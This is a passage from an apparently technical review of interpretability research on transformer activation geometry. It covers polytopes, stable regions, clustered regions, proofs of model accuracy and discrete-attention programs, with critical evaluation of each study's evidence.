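Some of the departures from that view may come from the autoencoder used to measure them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a longer version of the paper, notes that activations vary more in some directions than in others. An autoencoder may then place more of its vectors in the directions with more variation, which would make the vectors more alike.

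*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examines the type of autoencoder that Fel and colleagues used, which builds its vectors from averages of real activations. Its reported advantage is that separate training runs learn similar vectors, but Brzozowski and Chung found that those runs had started from identical vectors. When they used random starting points on a small language model, two runs ended about 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They also found that the cluster centres of DINOv2 activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.30, which falls to zero after the mean activation is subtracted. The finding about smooth variation within images does not depend on the autoencoder, so this criticism does not apply to it.

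Other recent work supports parts of the hypothesis but doesn't test all of it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that groups of directions describe the activations of vision models more compactly than single directions, and that the concepts it recovered typically have two to four dimensions. This fits the idea that concepts are regions, but those regions need not be convex or come from attention heads.

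In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences from five independent sources represented the sources in separate subspaces. About ten dimensions held 95% of the variance, while a joint representation would need 135. The data were artificial, with the independence built in, so natural images may behave differently. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for polytopes in language models by fitting simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, to groups of autoencoder features.

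### Geometric features as classifiers

Balestriero and colleagues used geometry to detect toxic text. Their classifier relies on regions of the feed-forward layers, defined by the sign of each neuron's input, rather than on the attention hulls. For each layer, they compute seven statistics over the tokens of a text. Four summarise how many neurons have a positive input, and three summarise how far the tokens are from the nearest region boundary. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 numbers per text.

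They tested the features on a mixture of web text, questions and Wikipedia comments. They created more toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random point in each of 20,000 web passages. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Classifier | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best of six existing detectors | 82.08% |
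| Llama-2-7B, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% |
| Mistral-7B, all layers, linear | 98.45% |
| Llama-2-7B, all layers, linear | 99.18% |

The paper's text gives 95.68% for the three-layer version, which took about 5 milliseconds per input. On a public benchmark of Wikipedia comments, a classifier using the Llama-2-7B features scored 99.88%, above the best competition entry at 98.85%. A linear classifier trained with only 10% of the labels averaged 86.30% over six kinds of toxicity.

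These results show that the features contain information about toxicity, but the first dataset may make the task too easy. An inserted sentence interrupts the passage around it, and the classifier may partly detect the interruption. Inserting harmless sentences into the other passages would test this. The new classifier also trained on this mixture of texts, and the existing detectors may not have.

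Even a perfect score would not explain how the model works, because a network can carry information about toxicity without using it. The classifier predicts a label that people gave to the text, whereas the first test for a region description is whether the region predicts the model's own output. To find out whether the regions affect that output, we would have to move activations across their boundaries. We would also want to know whether simpler statistics, such as the average length of the activations, classify the texts equally well.

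Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their features compress the activations aggressively and suit coarse tasks best. Two texts with different active neurons can have the same 224 numbers, because the statistics record how many neurons have positive inputs but not which ones. The classifier can flag a passage as toxic, but the word or the neurons responsible cannot be identified from its features.

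## Regions measured in trained models

Attention cells can be calculated from a head's keys. Researchers have used experiments to find regions that describe a whole trained model. Different studies place the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off, where the model's output changes abruptly, or where one cluster of activations (the vectors inside a model as it processes an input) ends and another begins. None of these definitions refers to which token receives the most attention in a head, so none of the resulting regions is an attention cell.

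### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing what a network has learned in terms of polytopes instead of single neurons, which often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Combinations of neurons, which correspond to directions in activation space, are often easier to interpret. But an activation's direction doesn't fully determine how the network responds. When Black and colleagues lengthened the activation for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

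In a ReLU network, the polytope that contains an activation determines which affine map the following layers apply to it. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, a list with a 1 for each neuron in those layers that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of entries in which they differ. For example, 1101 and 1001 have a Hamming distance of 1 because they differ only in the second entry.

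Neighbouring polytopes usually have similar affine maps. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron $i$ adds $u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x+b_i)$ to the output, where $u_i$ is the vector of its output weights. This term is zero up to the boundary where the neuron switches on, then grows in proportion to the distance beyond it, so crossing the boundary changes the output's slope but causes no jump. Black and colleagues therefore treat a group of neighbouring polytopes as the basic unit of meaning.

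These polytopes differ from attention cells because, in a transformer, their codes record the neurons of the feed-forward layers and not which token each head selects. Attention affects the codes indirectly, by adding to the vectors that later neurons take as input. Black and colleagues leave open how to describe polytopes when attention multiplies vectors from different positions. Their main language model, GPT-2 Small, uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so it has no exact polytopes and the codes are an approximation.

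### Three predictions about polytopes

The first prediction was that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. To test this, Black and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on activations from GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1, and most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning. Clustering the spline codes also produced clusters with recognisable meanings. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https". Later layers had clusters for groups of patients in medical trials, decimal points in numbers, and spans of time.

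This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. As Black and colleagues note, networks compute roughly smooth functions, so activations that lie close together tend to have similar meanings anyway. A stricter test would compare pairs of activations that are equally far apart but have different numbers of boundaries between them. Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, and most of these had a single meaning too, so some directions evidently keep their meaning across many polytopes.

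The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between activations with different meanings. Black and colleagues tested this on pairs of images in InceptionV1. They divided the Hamming distance between the two codes by the ordinary distance between the two activations, because images of different classes lie farther apart and would have more boundaries between them for that reason alone. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A Welch's t-test, which compares a difference in averages with its sampling error, gave $t=-14.7$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation even though the difference is small. The difference grew in later layers. In an untrained network, pairs from the same class did not have the lower density.

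The third prediction was that polytope boundaries limit the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, scaling an activation should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. The evidence supported this only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, and they thinned out as the activation grew longer. Yet the predicted class often changed at large lengths, where the activation crossed few boundaries.

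The predicted class can change inside a polytope because the network predicts the class with the highest output score. Suppose an activation stays in one polytope as its length $t$ grows, and two classes have scores $5+t$ and $2+2t$. The prediction changes at $t=3$, although no neuron has switched on or off.

Black and colleagues are unsure whether polytopes are worth the extra complexity. A spline code locates an activation in a region where inputs have similar meanings, but it does not break the activation into features a person could understand individually.

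### Polytopes and directions

After the paper came out, a reader objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they help interpret a network. They would help only if they made the network's computation easier to work out than directions do. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers the objection, because the pattern in boundary density appears only after training. But an interpreter can't work out what the network computes from a small difference in density.

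The reader also asked about normalisation. If meaning depended on polytopes, rescaling a vector could move it into a polytope with a different meaning, so training should favour meaningful directions. Sharkey found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and polytopes. If all boundaries pass through the origin, the polytopes are cones, like the cells of a head without distance penalties, and behave much like directions.

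In a transformer that normalises at the start of each layer, rescaling a token's vector doesn't change the next layer's output, but it may affect later layers. If the vector doubles while the other tokens stay fixed, the layer adds the same output as before to a doubled vector in the residual stream. The sum generally points in a different direction than it did before the doubling, so neurons in later layers may switch on or off.

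Sharkey also argued that each layer remains nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for nonlinearity somewhere. The reader agreed that networks are nonlinear but thought directions could still be the right unit. On this view, nonlinear layers turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the interpreter has to find out how. So they disagreed about whether polytopes make that easier, and the experiments of Black and colleagues do not settle the question.

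### Stable regions

We can also look for regions by changing an activation and measuring the change in the output. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports experiments that turned early activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. Random vectors used in place of real activations had no such plateau. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warns that this may only show that the model behaves strangely on activations it does not normally produce.

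Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features. These also lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Plateaus therefore seem to depend on properties of real activations that the artificial ones lack.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation towards another. They took the vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at the last token position after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced $A$ with a point on the line from $A$ to $B$, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved:

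$$d(\alpha)=\|F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\| .$$

Here $F$ gives the vector after the last layer, and $\alpha$ takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Dividing $d(\alpha)$ by $d(1)$ gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model Janiak and colleagues tested, predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Along the line between the two activations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They conclude that the activations lie in different stable regions, with a boundary at the jump. For another pair, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. They take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

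The straight line alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because dividing by $d(1)$ hides the size of the change. An output that moves by 0.1 in total can have the same curve as one that moves by 10. If two activations share a stable region, $d(1)$ should be small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

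They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and ran them through OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The median curve jumped more sharply in the larger models of each family. In the two OLMo models, the curve was almost straight before training and sharpened during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model.

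The median could become sharper because individual boundaries become steeper, or because more pairs of prompts fall into separate regions. To tell which, Janiak and colleagues mapped flat slices through three real activations in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. Before training, the output varied smoothly across a slice. Slices from later in training had large, nearly uniform areas with increasingly narrow borders. In some slices, regions also seemed to split during training, so both explanations may be partly right.

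When Janiak and colleagues changed the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump was smoother but still clear. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception. Stable regions may therefore depend on details of a model's design or training.

Stable regions depend on the combined effect of all the later layers, not on the winning token in one head, so they are different from attention cells. But a change in a head's winning token along the path might still cause a jump, so we need to test attention's contribution separately.

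### Does attention cause the jumps?

Janiak and colleagues change only the last token's vector. The causal mask keeps this change from reaching earlier tokens, so their keys and values stay fixed in every later layer while the last token's query moves. Attention cells would be exact in this setting if the last token's own key and value did not also change. At a low temperature, a query that crosses a cell boundary could in principle produce the same kind of curve as the whole model does.

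*Activation Plateaus* (2025) tests this directly in GPT-2 Large. The experiment follows a path between the activations of two prompts, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The path is curved to keep the vectors along it from becoming unusually short. The experiment first reproduces the plateaus and the jump between them. It then freezes the output of attention in every layer at its average over all steps of the path, which hardly changes the plateaus or the jump. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the same way removes the plateaus completely.

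In these examples, attention cells therefore do not account for the boundaries between stable regions. Attention may still be important to the prediction, because the averaged attention output contains information from the context, but the jump occurs even when attention does not vary along the path. The test covers only one model, and the prompts differ only in their last token. Attention might contribute more if they differed in an earlier word that a head has to attend to.

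The jump gets sharper and the plateaus flatter as more layers separate the changed activation from the point of measurement. At the boundary, each feed-forward layer responds more strongly to small changes in its input, and these effects roughly multiply. For example, if each of 35 layers stretched a small difference by 10%, together they would stretch it about 28-fold.

Normalisation does not seem to be necessary. *Activation Plateaus* reports nearly identical curves for a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation. However, that version started from a model trained with normalisation, so a model trained without it from the start might behave differently.

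### Regions where activations cluster

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, define regions by where activations occur, without measuring the model's output. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that treats each activation as a sample from one of $K$ overlapping clouds. Cloud $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a small set of directions, the columns of $W_k$, along which most of its variation lies. An activation from that cloud has the form

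$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon ,$$

where $z$ gives its position along those directions and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The fit adjusts the clouds so that the observed activations are as probable as possible. For any activation, the model then gives the probability that it came from each cloud. If we assign every activation to its most probable cloud, we get regions with definite boundaries.

Each cloud has its own spread, so the boundaries between these regions are generally curved. If all the clouds had the same spread, the regions would form a power diagram in suitably scaled coordinates, with the centres as sites. Different spreads can also split a region into separate pieces. Suppose two equally common clouds on a line are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow cloud is more probable between −1.57 and 1.57, and the broad one is more probable on either side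 of that interval.

These regions depend on the distribution of activations over many texts, so unlike attention cells, they stay in place when the context changes.

Shafran and colleagues fitted clouds to residual-stream activations about one third and two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each of these four points, they made separate fits with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds. Each fit used 100 million activations, and each cloud had ten directions. One region in Llama covered film and fiction genres, with directions that separated fantasy, television and detective stories. Another centred on the word "National", with directions that separated sports leagues from government bodies. Gemma's regions more often followed particular tokens, while most of Llama's covered broad topics.

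A single concept often spanned several regions. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 regions, using a language model to judge their themes. Of these, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The boundary between neighbours that share a theme may therefore mark only a small change of meaning, or none that a person would recognise.

To test whether the regions help explain behaviour, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark for locating where a model stores a particular piece of information. A method must select part of an activation so that changing that part changes the model's answer as intended. Three tasks concern the continent, country or language associated with an entity. The fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

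The table gives accuracy in per cent. PCA uses the directions of greatest variance, SAE uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, and MFA is the mixture of factor analysers. DBM and DAS are supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples. The PCA, SAE and MFA scores also involve some supervision, because a selection step uses labelled examples to choose among the parts each method finds.

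| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
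| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA scored above the sparse autoencoders in all eight rows and above DBM in five. It beat DAS only on the two continent tasks, narrowly in both cases, and scored more than 10 points below it on both multiple-choice tasks. Shafran and colleagues fitted new clouds to the benchmark's training data for this test, which may have helped MFA against autoencoders trained on general text.

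They also repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres of the clouds, without the directions within them. Accuracy stayed at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, but fell from 80% to 39% on the multiple-choice task. The centres therefore carry the usable information about continent, language and country, while the position of a multiple-choice answer depends on where the activation lies within a region. Even a well-chosen list of regions is not enough for a variable like this.

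Shafran and colleagues also used the centres to steer the models. They moved an activation $x$ part of the way to a centre $\mu_k$ by replacing it with $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$, and had the model continue the words "I think that". A language model then rated how well the continuation matched the region's theme and how fluent it was. On Gemma, the median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features. On Llama it was about a third higher, although the earlier of the two layers lowered the average. Using more clouds gave no consistent improvement.

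Two supervised baselines did better than MFA. One told the model which concept to discuss, and the other, ReFT-r1, learned steering directions from labelled examples. The experiment also tests the regions' centres more than their boundaries, because moving an activation towards a centre can change the text even if entering the region has no particular effect.

### How fine are the polytopes?

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B. The model's feed-forward layers contain gates, units that control how strongly other units contribute, and a change in a gate's sign corresponds roughly to a polytope boundary. While the output made a single jump, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign. This count excludes the model's other 23 layers and any gates that changed sign and then changed back. Janiak and colleagues call it a weak lower bound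 on the number of polytope boundaries along the path.

They acknowledge that their evidence for the size of stable regions is indirect. They compared the gates only at the two ends of the path, so the count does not show where the gates changed sign. If nearly all of them changed at the jump, a stable region could still contain few polytopes.

*Activation Plateaus* gives some evidence on this for GPT-2 Large. At each step of the path, it counts the feed-forward neurons that change sign and divides by the distance the layer's input has moved. This density rises moderately at the jump, and fairly consistently across layers, which fits the second prediction of Black and colleagues. Since the rise is only moderate, neurons probably also change sign on the plateaus, at least in early layers, where the input still moves steadily. An output can stay nearly constant while many neurons change sign,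 because each neuron's contribution starts from zero at the point where it changes sign and later layers can shrink the differences.

Shafran and colleagues chose the number of clouds in their mixture of factor analysers in advance, so that number is not evidence of how many regions matter. An attention head has at most ten cells on a ten-token prompt, so its cells are coarse compared with polytopes, but the freezing experiment suggests that crossing between these cells does not cause the jumps in the output.

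The number and size of stable regions in these models are still unknown, but exact polytopes appear to be much smaller than the regions that matter to the output. A list of polytopes would therefore separate many activations that produce almost the same output.

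## Region descriptions put to the test

A discrete description that captures what attention does should predict a model's answers on inputs that weren't used to build the description. Researchers have tested this by deriving accuracy guarantees from such descriptions, by substituting them into trained models, and by building models whose attention is discrete from the start. Almost all of these tests use small models and artificial tasks with known right answers.

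### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward layer or normalisation. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all possible lists correctly.

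The last number in the list provides the query, but the attention scores hardly depend on it. Each increase of 1 in a number adds about 1.236 to its score after division by the temperature, so 40 gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of 39. The head then copies what it attends to. The model answers with the number that has the highest output score, and full attention to a number would raise its output score above the others by 21.7 on average.

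The largest number is therefore the winning token for practically every query, but this doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the losing tokens can outweigh it together. The list 40, 39, 39, 39 shows how close this can get. The weight on 40 is

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1.236}}\approx0.534,$$

and the three copies of 39 share the other 0.466. The head therefore puts 40 ahead of 39 by only about $21.7\times(0.534-0.466)\approx1.5$. For the list 40, 38, 38, 38, the weight on 40 rises to 0.80 and its lead to about 13. The last number's embedding also reaches the output directly, bypassing the head, and adds output scores with a typical size of 2.5. These could overturn a lead of 1.5 but hardly one of 13.

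These averages illustrate the mechanism, but a proof has to use each model's actual numbers. The most direct proof runs the model on all $64^4$ lists, about 17 million, which takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues shorten the proof with a fact about softmax averages. If two positions hold different numbers, a wrong answer's lead over the right one always lies between its lead when both positions hold the first number and its lead when both hold the second. The worst case therefore has the same number in every free position.

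As a result, lists with at most three different numbers can stand in for all the others: the largest number, the last number and one more. For the list 40, 12, 39, 7, the proof checks lists such as 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 39, 39, 7. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each combination of these three numbers, and each possible number of copies, compute the attention weights from the scores.
2. Convert the weights into the right answer's lead over every wrong answer, assuming the least favourable order of the tokens.
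3. Mark the combination as safe if the right answer leads in every comparison.
4. Count the lists whose stand-ins are all safe, and divide by $64^4$.

This guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every list. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly lists that the model gets right but the proof can't certify, because the proof rejects a list if even one stand-in is unsafe.

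The shorter proof's advantage grows with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the shorter proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### How the guarantee weakens

The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, because it goes through combinations of three numbers. To reduce it, Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that consider only two numbers at a time. These proofs require every number below the largest to be at least some gap $g$ below it, and assume the worst about all such numbers at once. They count any list with a smaller number within that gap as wrong. This excludes a share of about $1-\big((65-g)/64\big)^4$, which is 6% of lists for a gap of 2 and 23% for a gap of 5.

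They also simplified the attention scores. The scores hardly depend on the query, so 64 numbers, one for each possible key token, describe them almost completely. In the full table of scores, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The table below shows the guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the models, for several levels of simplification.

| Description used in the proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Guarantee, 4 numbers | Guarantee, 20 numbers |
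|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 88.4% |
| Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| Pairs, simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | 54.7% |
| Pairs, simplified scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| Pairs, simplified scores with a cheaper error bound | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | 32.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever its description leaves out, even if the omitted part is harmless in practice. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose scores fitted the simplified pattern more closely, so it partly measures how faithful the description is.

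But it also measures the skill of the prover. When two terms depend on the same number, a crude proof may use a different worst-case value of that number for each term. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared number into one term. Without this step, the guarantee in the second row drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the description of the model stays the same.

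The simplified scores come from the product of several matrices, and simplifying that product causes little error. But if we simplify each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst way, we overestimate the error by orders of magnitude and the guarantee becomes useless. A deep transformer multiplies and adds many more such terms, so Gross and colleagues see these compounding error estimates as a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

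This is an easy case for cells, because almost every query selects the same token. The proofs show that the gaps between scores can determine a model's answers on every possible input, but they hardly test whether crossing from one cell to another matters.

Later work extended the approach to transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes building the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but shares its features across layers. When the crosscoder was trained with an added penalty, the network kept a significant share of its performance with each feed-forward neuron using only its strongest feature for a given input. For attention, the paper offers only some hope that a small set of feature interactions would be enough.

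### Simplified models on familiar and new inputs

A proof covers every possible input but has to assume the worst case. We can also substitute the simplified description into the model and see whether the model's predictions change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using transformers that had learned to close brackets. The training texts were balanced strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back.

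The model has two layers with one head each. The first head attends broadly and helps to work out how deeply each bracket is nested. The second uses the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head in three ways:

- They grouped its queries and keys into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
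- They replaced softmax with hard attention.

They computed the clusters and the directions from 1,000 training sequences; hard attention needs no data. They then compared each simplified model with the original on bracket patterns seen in training, on new patterns, and on brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original model was perfect on the patterns it had seen, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

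With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which still answered almost perfectly. A model simplified by clustering showed a similar gap. Someone who studied either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original performs on new inputs.

The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. With eight directions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the clusters might have worked better if the data had included deeper nesting. But deeper nesting might not help if the original model represents an important feature weakly, because both methods favour whatever varies most.

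Hard attention is the closest of these to a test of attention cells, since it keeps only the highest-scoring token and discards the other weights. It agreed well with the original model on familiar and new bracket patterns. On deeper nesting, it agreed less and was slightly more accurate. In some of these cases, the original head scored the correct bracket highest but spread too much weight over the others, and the model made a mistake that hard attention avoids. Judging the model by its attention cells would therefore have overestimated its accuracy.

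Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of computer code, each with four layers of four heads. They trained the models on Java functions, then reduced the queries and keys of one head at a time to a few directions. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. One reason may be that the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

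The gap was larger for tasks that require the model to find a specific earlier token. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement to 75% when the model had to repeat an earlier word in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text.

The code experiment didn't test hard attention, so the evidence for cells comes from a single head in a small bracket model. In that model, the winning token was a good guide on familiar inputs and on one kind of new input, but misleading on another. These experiments also simplified only one head at a time, and errors might grow if several were simplified together.

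### Models with discrete attention by design

We can avoid the gap between a model and its description by training the model in a form that converts exactly into the description. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer so that it converts into a Python program. Its vectors store a fixed set of named variables, such as the current token or its position. The main type of attention head learns, for each value of one query variable, which value of one key variable to match.

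One such head might learn to match a query at position 5 with position 4. The head puts all its weight on the matching token and copies one of that token's variables. If several tokens match, it picks the closest, and if none does, it picks the marker at the start of the text. The queries can take only a few values, so a table of rules replaces the cells. Other heads count matching tokens, and the feed-forward layers become lookup tables. During training, the model uses a smooth approximation to these discrete choices that gradually becomes sharper.

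Friedman and colleagues trained such models on seven tasks with sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0% |
| Sort the tokens | 99.8% |
| Reverse the tokens | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one kind | 99.3% |
| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.1% |
| Count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.4% |
| List the tokens by frequency | 75.7% |

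The programs did worse on longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Standard transformers also did worse, but they beat the programs on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On a more realistic task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, a program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2.

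The programs are exact, but they aren't always easy to understand. A sorting program with two layers of four heads ran to about 300 lines of Python, and many of its rules were shortcuts. For example, one head attends to a 1 near the start of the output, if there is one, which makes the model more likely to output 1 there. Further along, the same head attends to a 4 instead. A person can follow each rule, but explaining how the model sorts takes many of them.

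These results show what a model with hard attention can learn, but a standard transformer may solve the same tasks differently. Standard models may do better because soft attention can express more, or because discrete models are harder to train. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, since people can write programs in the same form that would solve many of these tasks perfectly.

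The same limit applies to the piecewise-linear tropical attention of Hashemi and colleagues, which stayed sharp on long Quickselect inputs. They also tested it on other algorithmic problems, such as Knapsack (choosing items to fit within a weight limit), on inputs that differed from the training data. It outperformed ordinary softmax and softmax with an adaptive temperature on almost all tasks.

Hashemi and colleagues take the stable attention pattern as strong evidence that the tropical model learned the structure of the problem. The pattern is consistent with that, but moving inputs across the boundaries would test it more directly. They also tested the design only on synthetic problems, not on language or images. The comparison with softmax attention suggests that it lacks the property that makes the tropical model's regions useful on longer inputs.

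### Programs extracted from ordinary softmax models

Programs that researchers extract from a transformer after normal training are more relevant to ordinary transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts such programs from small GPT-2-style models. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The paper's version keeps softmax, so a program can include attention heads that spread their weight over many tokens.

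The method first rewrites the whole model as a program. This requires replacing layer normalisation with a linear operation, which works for only some models. The program contains explicit tables of scores between tokens and positions, like the tables for one-layer models described earlier. It also has a line for nearly every path through the network. A one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines, but a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives more than 16 million.

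The method then removes lines that hardly affect the predictions and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position". For finding the most frequent character in a string, it reduced both models to equivalent three-line programs.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program matches the model's predictions at every position where the model had to make one. They trained the models on sequences shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. At least one model handled the longer sequences on 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and extraction worked on all 8 of those but none of the other 3. For formal languages, such as sets of balanced bracket strings, at least one model handled the longer sequences in 14 of 17 cases, and extraction worked for 9 of those 14 and none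 of the other 3.

A short description may therefore be possible mainly for models that have learned a general rule. But Huang and colleagues generally kept the model that performed best on longer sequences for each task, so these counts describe selected models. Extraction can also fail because layer normalisation is hard to simplify, as it was for one of the bracket languages, even if the model follows a simple rule.

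The extracted programs show where winning tokens are informative. A model that copies strings of distinct tokens uses two attention steps. In the first, each position attends to the one before it and stores that token. In the second, the current position attends to the position that stored the current token and retrieves the token there as the next output. At both steps, we know nearly everything about what the model does once we know the winning token.

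By contrast, in a model that checks brackets nested up to four deep, the head gives every token the same weight, so all tokens tie for every query and the cells are meaningless. The head outputs the proportions of opening and closing brackets, and a later step compares them. That step allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets so far, and allows the string to end if the numbers are equal.

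The sorting model uses both kinds of attention. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and then an end marker. At each number, the head gives the highest scores to slightly larger numbers, so at 9 it selects 10. At 15 there is no larger number, so the head spreads its weight over many tokens, and a later step responds to this spread by ending the list. One token may still score slightly higher than the rest, but the model relies on no token having a clear lead. A description of this head would need to include the size of the lead as well as which token scores highest.

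### Testing cells in a current language model

The same approach could test attention cells in a full-sized language model. For every query in a set of new texts, we would record the winning token in each head and replace the head's output with what the cell predicts. The simplest prediction is the winner's value. A fairer one would estimate the winner's typical weight from other texts and apply the remaining weight to the average of the other tokens' values. We would then run the rest of the model and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones.

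The comparison needs a baseline that ignores the query. If nearly all of a head's queries select an attention sink, a constant output might preserve the model's predictions as well as the winning token does, in which case the cells would not explain the result. The test should therefore report how much the winning token improves on a constant output, especially for queries that select a token other than the sink.

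The test should also replace the outputs of many heads at once, because a single head may have little influence on the final prediction, and a poor description of it could go unnoticed. Small errors in many heads could add up, cancel out or grow from layer to layer, and Gross and colleagues show that it is hard to predict which will happen.

To test whether the boundaries matter, we would also compare moves of the same size that cross a cell boundary with moves that stay within a cell, keeping the keys fixed. Some texts should be longer than usual or in less familiar languages, because results from the bracket models suggest that agreement on ordinary inputs may not extend to unusual ones.

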